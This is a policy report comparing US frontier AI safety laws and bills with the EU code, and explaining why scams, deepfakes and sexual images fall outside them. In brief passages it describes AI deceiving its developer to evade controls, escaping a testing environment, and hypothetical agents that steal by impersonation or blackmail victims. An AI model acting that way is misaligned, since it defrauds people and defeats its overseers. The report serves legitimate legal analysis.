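# Why narrow AI safety laws leave out deepfakes and scams, and what pre-release testing can and cannot do

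## The harms, the laws and the tests in question

The best-known AI safety laws in the United States place duties on the few companies that build the most powerful AI models, and cover only catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines this roughly as the risk that a model contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biological weapon designed with AI or an AI-run attack on a power grid would qualify. In this report, "narrow safety laws" means laws of this type.

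The AI harms that people meet most often include cloned voices on the telephone, fake investment advisers and fake nudes of classmates. These present harms, meaning AI harms that already happen often, fall almost entirely outside the narrow laws. This seems odd, because the evidence for them is much firmer than the evidence for catastrophe. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat the misuse of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images as well documented, but add that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) put misuse and crime among the most pressing current concerns, and write that the conditions that could trigger an AI catastrophe are still poorly understood.

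### Fraud

Voice-cloning software copies a person's voice from a recording and can then speak any text in it. Companies sell it for narration and dubbing. Criminals use it to phone a parent or grandparent in the voice of a relative who claims to be in trouble and to need money at once, which the FBI calls a distress scam. They can also use it to imitate a chief executive and ask an employee to wire a payment.

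Phishing messages, sent mostly by email and text, trick the reader into opening a harmful link, handing over a password or sending money. An ordinary chatbot can write them in large numbers, in fluent English and in the style of a particular executive. Investigators call the scheme business email compromise when the sender poses as a company's officer or supplier to divert payments.

Investment scams take longer and cost victims far more. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes how the cryptocurrency version usually works. A stranger makes contact through a text message, an advertisement, social media or a dating app, moves the conversation to a messaging service, and often introduces the victim to a group of supposed experts. The victim sends money to a fake trading platform, sees fake profits there and sends more. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers demand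 taxes and fees, then vanish. Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes, using trafficked people as forced labour. AI lets scammers hold thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently, and make videos in which a celebrity or chief executive appears to endorse the investment. Romance scams use much the same tools, a false profile and a chatbot's script, but lure victims with affection.

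The FBI's report also has the most useful official count of AI-related internet crime, based on complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025, the first year the bureau tracked AI this way, it recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, business email compromise for $30 million and romance scams for $19 million. Distress scams, which usually feature in warnings about voice cloning, account for little more than $5 million. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of the losses. The $893 million total is not far below the $1 billion threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophe, but it is the sum of thousands of separate losses, averaging about $40,000 per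 complaint.

The count depends on victims knowing that AI played a part, and the FBI thinks many do not. This probably matters most for phishing, since people can seldom tell whether a chatbot wrote an email. Only 803 of the 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints mention AI. The count may also include some scams that did not use AI, because someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading bot" could well mention AI in the complaint.

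The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, including losses that victims never reported. The method, set out in the federation's *The Scam Economy*, is to multiply the FBI's loss figures by 7.1, because a 2017 government survey found that only about 14% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. This assumes that victims of AI-enabled fraud today are as likely to report it as fraud victims were in 2017, and it does not correct for complainants who didn't notice that AI was used. The $6.3 billion is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

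Figures for fraud as a whole are larger. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gives 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. Those totals cover fraud with or without AI, and they can't be added to the FBI's because the FTC's database already includes reports from IC3. Allowing for unreported fraud, the agency estimates that the true cost for 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion. Text messages were the most common first contact, but scams that began on social media cost victims the most. Reported losses to social media scams had grown to eight times their 2020 level, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026).

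### Deepfakes and sexual images

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio clip or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The celebrity endorsements in investment scams are deepfakes. Consultants, partisans and groups tied to foreign governments have used the same image, video and voice generators to make political deepfakes, which are meant to sway or discredit someone. Political deepfakes spread on social media and sometimes by telephone. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording.

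Evidence on scale is weakest for election deepfakes. Researchers collect clips that attracted notice, but they cannot tell from these how many voters saw a clip, let alone how many believed it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content in controlled experiments, but this does not establish its effect on elections.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images, real or AI-made, that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. AI-made images are typically produced with a nudification tool, a website, app or chatbot feature that turns an ordinary photograph into a nude or sexual one. The tool takes no skill to use, and the user may well be someone the victim knows, such as a former partner or a schoolmate. The images spread through group chats, social media and pornography sites.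 Rebecca Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% reported that they had been victims of synthetic intimate imagery. The figure excludes people who never learn that an image of them exists, and the responses predate the tools of the past two years.

More recent figures cover minors in the United Kingdom, where under-18s can report sexual images of themselves to a helpline called Report Remove. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, runs it with the counselling service Childline. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 397 reports in all of 2025 that included images the child believed to be fake, and 420 in the first half of 2026. These figures rely on the children's own judgement, include ordinary photo editing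 as well as AI, and come only from children who knew of the helpline and felt able to use it.

Sexual images of children are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes AI-made images where the law provides for it. Offenders make these AI images with generators they have adapted for the purpose. One method, low-rank adaptation, can adapt a model to reproduce a particular child's likeness from as few as 20 pictures in as little as 15 minutes, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). IWF analysts find the resulting images on both the dark web and mainstream commercial platforms. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that some members of the public clicked on advertisements on ordinary social media and were led to AI companion sites that generate criminal images.

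In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. It identified 3,443 AI-made videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. Its count of AI-made images has kept rising, from 4,512 in all of 2025 to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). These two image counts exclude videos, so they are not comparable with the 8,029. All of these figures cover only material that analysts found and checked. They can grow because analysts look harder as well as because offenders make more, and they exclude material that never leaves an offender's computer. AI-made material also remains a small share of all the CSAM on which the IWF acts.

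The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which takes reports from the public and from technology companies, counted 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 total mostly reflects Amazon's search of its own AI training data. Amazon sent 1.1 million of that year's reports, and none contained anything investigators could act on. According to Bloomberg, as cited in a post at Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, Amazon had scanned its training data and matched files there to known images of real victims. Amazon says none of the 380,000 reports it sent in the first half of 2025 concerned AI-made material. Of the 1.5 million reports, NCMEC attributes only about 7,000 to users who made or possessed AI-made CSAM, and some 30,000 more to attempts to make it.

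### Frontier models and the time before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more computing power than a legal threshold, usually 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions. Few companies train models at this scale. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 reaches five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, because its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Many of the tools behind present harms come from outside these companies. A voice cloner or a nudification app can run on a far smaller model, often an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and then run or change without the developer's safeguards.

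Developers usually release a frontier model weeks or months after its initial training ends. In that time they refine the model to follow instructions and decline certain requests, add filters that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs, and test the result, sometimes with outside evaluators. Managers then decide whether to release it and how: in the company's own app, through a paid connection for other firms' software, or as open weights. SB 53 also requires the developer to publish a report before release on the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. These tests can change what a company does. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues note, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

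Pre-deployment testing, also called pre-release testing, means examining a model before release to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. In a capability evaluation, testers try to draw out the model's full ability at a task, such as breaking into a computer network. In a safeguard test, they send harmful requests, some disguised, and record whether the model or the product around it refuses or blocks them. Red teaming, which Qiao and colleagues define as a dedicated search for vulnerabilities, limitations and opportunities for misuse, can serve either purpose. For present harms, the safeguard test is usually more informative. Chatbots are already known to be able to write a plausible email from a bank, but it is much less obvious whether one will do so for a thief who claims to be training bank staff.

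### The laws and the four views

The narrow laws have a short history:

- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law of this type.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act.
- 2026: Illinois takes up the same approach in SB 315.
- July 2026: the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, appears in Congress.

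People who defend the narrow scope of these laws argue that fraud is already illegal whatever tool the offender uses, and that a law for a handful of developers should deal with dangers that only their models pose. Qiao and colleagues divide the work similarly, with prompt response and containment for harms that happen often and spread fast, and tests before release where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Critics reply that legislators and the public have limited attention, and that talk of catastrophe diverts it from people AI is already harming.

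Others accept rules on release but want them to cover present harms too. The IWF takes this position on CSAM, and calls on companies to evaluate and safeguard their models before release. Still others reject both the narrow laws and that extension. They think legislators should leave models alone and regulate uses, with duties on the company that sells a nudification app, the platform that carries a scam advertisement, or the consultant who orders the robocall.

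## What the narrow laws cover, and why most deepfakes and scams fall outside

Deepfakes and scams fall outside SB 53 because of how it defines catastrophic risk, not because a clause excludes them. Almost all the law's duties depend on that term. A danger has to meet all of several conditions to fit the definition, and most present harms fail at least two.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a harm of a stated size. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the size of the harm alongside the three things the model might do, as though any one of them would be enough.

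### The filters in SB 53

A frontier model must pass the threshold of 10^26 operations and also be a foundation model, meaning it learned from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. A program that only clones voices is not general enough to qualify, and a small open-weight image model used in a nudification app falls below the computing threshold. Someone who downloaded a frontier-sized open-weight model and adapted it to make nudes would probably not be a frontier developer either, because the law reserves the term for those who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The company that trained the original model would still have duties under the law, but these mostly concern catastrophic risk.

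The $500 million revenue threshold, which counts affiliates, determines which companies owe the main duties and is separate from the definition of catastrophic risk. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must do little more than publish a short report on each model, report serious incidents promptly, and be honest about catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated less than three weeks before the governor signed the bill.

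The harm has to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damaged or lost property. Property can be intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency presumably counts, but a fall in share value does not. If a deepfake of a chief executive announcing a bankruptcy cut a company's market value by $5 billion, none of that loss would count toward the threshold. The definition also does not cover damage to reputations, privacy or elections, however many people it affects.

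The harm must also arise from a single incident, a phrase the law does not define. The FBI's yearly total for internet crime losses is about twenty times the threshold, but it combines many separate incidents.

Finally, the frontier model has to do one of these things in the incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
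- evade the control of its developer or user.

The item on theft includes "theft by false pretense", the old legal name for getting someone's property by lying to them. Most of the scams in the FBI's count fit that description, so the list does include fraud. Ordinary scams still fall outside the law because they are too small and because they don't meet the condition that no human meaningfully oversees the conduct. In the investment schemes the FBI describes, people run the fraud and AI is one of their tools.

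Even a danger that meets all of these tests is excluded if it comes from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion matters most for text, because scam scripts and phishing templates have circulated online for decades and the law would not count a chatbot's reproduction of one. It matters less for deepfakes, since a new image of a particular person has no earlier source. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

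These limits are deliberate. The act's opening findings name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and state the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Legislators added several of the limits late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exclusion for public information, the higher revenue threshold and the rule on share values among changes made to address opponents' objections.

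### Four cases

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video call in which deepfakes impersonated the chief financial officer and other colleagues. A court could well treat this as one incident, and the deception looks like theft by false pretense. But the fraud still falls outside the narrow laws, because the loss was a fortieth of the $1 billion threshold and because criminals planned the call and directed the payments. The model probably would not qualify either, since software that swaps a face or clones a voice is usually specialised. Even if a frontier model had written the whole script, the fraud would still be excluded because of the amount and the human direction.

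The New Hampshire robocall, which used a clone of President Biden's voice, falls outside the narrow laws because it did not kill or injure anyone or take anyone's property. It would still fall outside if it had been played to every voter in the country. A robocall campaign that a frontier model devised and ran alone, without a consultant like Steve Kramer to order it, would also fall outside, because election interference is not one of the listed crimes.

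It is harder to say whether the laws cover an image tool that digitally undresses millions of people. A stand-alone app most likely falls below the computing threshold, so the laws would not apply. If the tool is a feature of a frontier developer's chatbot, as with xAI's Grok, the image generator may still be a separate, smaller model. In that case, the laws could apply only if the chatbot had materially contributed to the harm.

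If the model qualifies, the next question is whether the people in the images have suffered "serious injury", which the law does not define. One argument for including psychological harm is that the act uses "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere, so the plain "serious injury" in the definition of catastrophic risk ought to mean something wider. The amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act have a similar mixture of phrases. But "serious injury" appears next to "death", and the findings are about weapons, hacking and loss of control, which suggest physical harm. The physical reading seems likelier, though the drafting argument is respectable and a court could accept it.

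Even if a court did, it would not help the victims much. A million requests for a million images are hard to call a single incident. More importantly, making a sexual image of someone is not one of the listed routes. It is not a weapon, a cyberattack, murder, extortion or theft, and calling it assault would stretch the word too far. The user also directs the AI by uploading the photograph and asking for the nude. NCII could meet the definition only in an extreme case. For example, an unsupervised AI agent might make nude images of many people and blackmail them, which would be extortion. More than 50 of them would then have to die or suffer serious injury, and a court would have to treat the campaign as one incident.

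In the last case, an unsupervised AI agent steals more than $1 billion by deception. It could, for example, impersonate a bank's counterparties and persuade the bank's staff to make a series of transfers. SB 53 covers this if the agent runs on a frontier model. Theft by false pretense is enough, even without a weapon or hacking.

The law leaves two points unclear. The first is whether one agent's campaign against many victims is a single incident. At about $40,000 a victim, the average in the FBI's AI-related complaints, it would take some 25,000 victims to reach $1 billion. The second is what makes oversight meaningful. For the same losses, a theft is inside the definition if the criminal starts the agent and walks away, but may be outside it if the criminal reviews the agent's targets each morning.

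The developer would face these questions first, because SB 53 requires it to assess such risks in advance. An assessor could reasonably spend time on autonomous financial crime, but would have no reason under the law to ask whether the model helps a person run a romance scam.

### The other bills and the European code

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two states. Governor Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not include that ban, and it repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk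 almost word for word. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that this focus is unusual among the states, where most AI laws and bills deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. The states' narrow laws have grown more alike, though. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding bills made little progress, while modest ones that match existing industry practice became law.

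Illinois's SB 315 is a similar measure. It was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the California and New York laws and a draft federal bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released that draft in June 2026 and turned its part on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act in July.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a rival bill. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. The draft covers when the government may block a model. The best guide to the computing and size thresholds is the policy framework that Anthropic published in June. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the bill represents this framework.

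| Law or bill | Training compute | Companies with the main duties | Size of harm | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property, in a single incident | Weapons help; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, including theft by false pretense; escape from control |
| RAISE, as amended | Same | Same | Same | Same |
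| Illinois SB 315 | Same | A revenue threshold | Broadly the same; single incident kept | Broadly the same |
| FRONTIER Act | Same | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development; more duties above $5 billion and $10 billion | Same | Adds help with cyber weapons; keeps theft by false pretense |
| Anthropic's draft | Over 10^25 in the June framework | In the June framework, AI revenue above $500 million a year or AI research spending above $1 billion | Same figures, but the risk must be imminent before the government can block a model | Biological weapon, cyberattack or escape from control; reports mention no theft route |

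Both RAISE and the FRONTIER Act keep the exclusion for public information. The Future of Privacy Forum noticed that the June draft of the federal bill did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Someone could therefore have argued for adding up losses from many frauds, although frauds directed by people would still have had trouble fitting the listed routes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restores the single-incident requirement.

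The bill also adds cyber weapons to the route for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which has no condition about human oversight. If a gang used a frontier model to build hacking tools and stole more than $1 billion from a payment network, the bill would probably cover the theft even if people directed every step. It would not cover the gang if, under the same human direction, it used the model to trick victims into handing over that sum. If Congress dropped the oversight condition for fraud as well, the effect would be limited, because few frauds reach $1 billion in one incident.

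The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. That seems odd given that Anthropic (2026), in its June framework, says the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests a threshold based on capabilities.

Anthropic's draft would narrow the list of routes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If that is the whole list, the draft would not cover the agent that steals $1 billion by deception unless it also hacked something or escaped its developer's control. The June framework is less clear on this. It recommends a definition in line with SB 53, which would cover theft, but fraud is not among the four dangers that Quartz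 (2026) lists from it: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The act ties that risk to a model's reach and to harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. It doesn't set a minimum number of casualties or amount of financial damage, or require that the harm come from a single incident. Unlike under California's law, many small harms can therefore add up to a systemic risk.

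The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models fills in the details of the act, and companies sign it to show that they comply. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation concerns efforts to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, so it might well include a large campaign of political deepfakes. The code mentions child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images only as examples to consider when looking for other systemic risks, and each company judges whether they pose a systemic risk for its own model. Fraud is not among the four risks either, and would have to fall under a broader heading, such as risks to society as a whole. The code covers more than any of the American texts, but its firmest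 requirements concern much the same dangers.

### What the laws make developers do

A model that meets every part of the definition is legal under SB 53, but its developer has to write about the danger, publish what it writes and report certain events.

The main document is a "frontier AI framework", in which a large developer describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, checks its models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release. A "transparency report" accompanies each new model and summarises the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The law does not prescribe the tests or define what result would be too dangerous. The California Assembly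 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

SB 53 is therefore a disclosure law, but it also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company commits in its framework to a biological-weapons evaluation before each release, it breaks the law by skipping one. Companies can lawfully do less if they commit to less in their frameworks.

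Incident reports follow the same narrow definition. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The term covers these events:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
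- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A company that discovers a scam ring using its chatbot to write to thousands of pensioners does not have to report it under this list. SB 53 comes closest to addressing present harms in the transparency report, where the company describes intended uses and restrictions. A ban on sexual images of real people would normally appear there, but the law does not require the company to test whether the ban works.

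RAISE uses the same structure with tighter terms. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. SB 315 has the same 72-hour limit and also requires an independent third-party audit, which is new among the state laws. California's legislators had removed a similar requirement, due to start in 2030, from SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act goes furthest of the American texts. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for the frameworks, and every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own. The very large ones would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private assessor with a government licence and access to unredacted records, systems and staff. This assessor would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which is much harder than checking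 whether the company followed its framework. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. That standard leaves so much to the assessor's judgment that two competent assessors could easily disagree.

The bill comes close to requiring a test. An assessor seeking a licence must submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use and report at least every six months, and the government can order an extra assessment at any time. But the bill does not specify which tests to run on the model, and a company can release a model without waiting for a favourable report. Federal testing before release remains voluntary under a June 2026 executive order, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and concerns national security and cybersecurity.

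The bill instead gives the Secretary of Commerce power to intervene. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A wave of voice-cloning fraud would not justify such an order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the limits. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

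The FRONTIER Act does extend to present harms in one small way. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework. The federal bill forbids knowingly inaccurate statements on any subject that the transparency report must cover, including intended uses and restrictions. A company that knowingly misdescribed its restrictions on sexual images in that report could face a penalty, but the bill would not require it to have any restrictions.

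Article 55 of the EU's AI Act contains the clearest requirement to test. It obliges providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the reporting duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain, which may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a security incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

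Anthropic's draft bill also provides for outside evaluators, and much of the anger about it concerns how weak they would be. They would register with Commerce and could certify themselves, with no licence and no federal standards to meet. The company could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent risk, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to order a halt, and no other agency could suspend the model.

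Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says this arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide every question without deference to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require it to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions on company security than the FRONTIER Act, and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research.

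Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the draft's language on displacing state law "not precise enough", and the company has promised to rewrite it. It has also suggested that later proposals will deal with some of the other complaints. The critics Hashim quotes want a stronger law against catastrophe, and none of their objections concerns scams, political deepfakes or sexual images.

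## The case for keeping safety laws narrow

Most defenders of narrow scope accept that fraud and sexual deepfakes do serious harm, but want other laws to deal with them. California's legislature took this approach in 2024 and 2025, each year passing one bill on catastrophic risk and separate bills on particular present harms.

### How California divided the work

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, a much stricter 2024 bill on catastrophic risk. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill's main duties. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, $500 million in damage caused in certain ways, or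 other equally serious harms.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power and ignored how people used them. It would have applied stringent standards to a large model even for basic tasks, but none to a small model even if it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom thought small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing.

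The message also defends the division of work. Newsom wrote that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks". Two of them protect performers from deepfakes of their likenesses, as GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* notes. With the bills he signed a year later, shortly after SB 53, the separate laws include:

- AB 2602 and AB 1836 (2024), which restrict digital replicas, meaning AI copies of the voice or likeness of living and dead performers;
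- AB 1831 and SB 1381 (2024), which extend the criminal law on CSAM to AI-made images;
- SB 926 (2024), which makes it a crime to create and distribute sexual deepfakes that cause the person shown serious emotional distress;
- AB 2655 and AB 2839 (2024), on deceptive election deepfakes, which a federal judge struck down in August 2025;
- SB 243 (2025), which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to take steps against showing sexual images to minors;
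- AB 621 (2025), which lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue companies that knowingly keep deepfake pornography services running.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, which reported in June 2025. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the expert report at length and presents SB 53 as an attempt to carry out its recommendations.

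Newsom's veto message only partly supports the case for narrow laws. It backs the separate bills, but his main complaint, that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, applies equally to the law he signed a year later.

### Crimes that already have courts and agencies

Fraud, extortion and making CSAM were crimes long before AI. Police, courts and agencies such as the FTC already deal with these crimes, which have identifiable victims. No public body had comparable powers over a model that might help cause a disaster. After the veto, Wiener said the companies "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. Newsom had pointed to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, but companies were free to ignore the guidance it was writing.

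The gap was still there at the federal level in June 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department, alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Congress had not designed export controls for anything like a frontier model, so officials had to improvise, whether or not their decision was wise. Bullock objects that the company received no due process.

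Illegality alone cannot justify leaving fraud out, though, because murder, hacking and building biological weapons are crimes too. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that SB 1047 dealt with "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today". A better argument is that the law can do more after a fraud than after a mass killing. A court can jail a fraudster and sometimes order repayment, and the sentence may deter others. After an attack that kills thousands, a prosecution can't undo much, and the damage could exceed what any developer can pay. Legislators who want to prevent such an attack have to impose duties beforehand.

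The best reply is that existing law reaches the user, usually after the harm, but seldom reaches the company that made the tool. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, argues that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm", because a developer cannot foresee or block every misuse. But a user who runs an investment scam may be in a compound in Southeast Asia, beyond the practical reach of American prosecutors. The developer is within reach, but it is generally liable for a customer's fraud only if it helped with the scheme and knew about it, which the maker of a general-purpose chatbot rarely will.

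The blogger thezvi, who supported SB 1047, made a related point about catastrophe in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that once companies have developed an unsafe system, the state cannot enforce rules on what people do with it. This is at least as true when a teenager runs an open-weight image generator on a laptop.

I think this reply refutes the claim that existing criminal law is enough for present harms, but it does not settle which law should contain a new duty on toolmakers. AB 621 puts such a duty in a separate law on sexual deepfakes.

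### Learning from small harms

Another argument for acting beforehand is that an engineered pandemic might not allow a second attempt at preventing it. By contrast, fraud happens thousands of times a day, so a bank can change how it confirms payments, see whether losses fall, and try again. Legislators can also redraft a deepfake law that a court strikes down. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank quoted in the committee's 2024 analysis, expects regulation to come too late if legislators wait for concrete harms from frontier models.

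The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection uses the term "evidence dilemma", from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, for the choice between acting on thin evidence, which may produce useless measures, and waiting for better evidence, which may leave society unprepared. Disclosure is a compromise because it commits the state to little and produces information. The expert report draws on the history of tobacco and energy companies, which knew of dangers well before the public did. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about lung cancer, and energy companies' own simulations predicted later harms.

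Incident reports could also let regulators learn from accidents that hurt nobody. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. She wanted such events reported, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

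Critics can answer that people learn little from frequent harm unless someone collects the evidence and acts on it. The FBI has only one year of figures on AI-related complaints, and the narrow laws require no reports of scams. Small harms can also be irreversible for the victim. A pensioner may never recover her savings, and a schoolgirl cannot take back a fake nude once her classmates have copied it.

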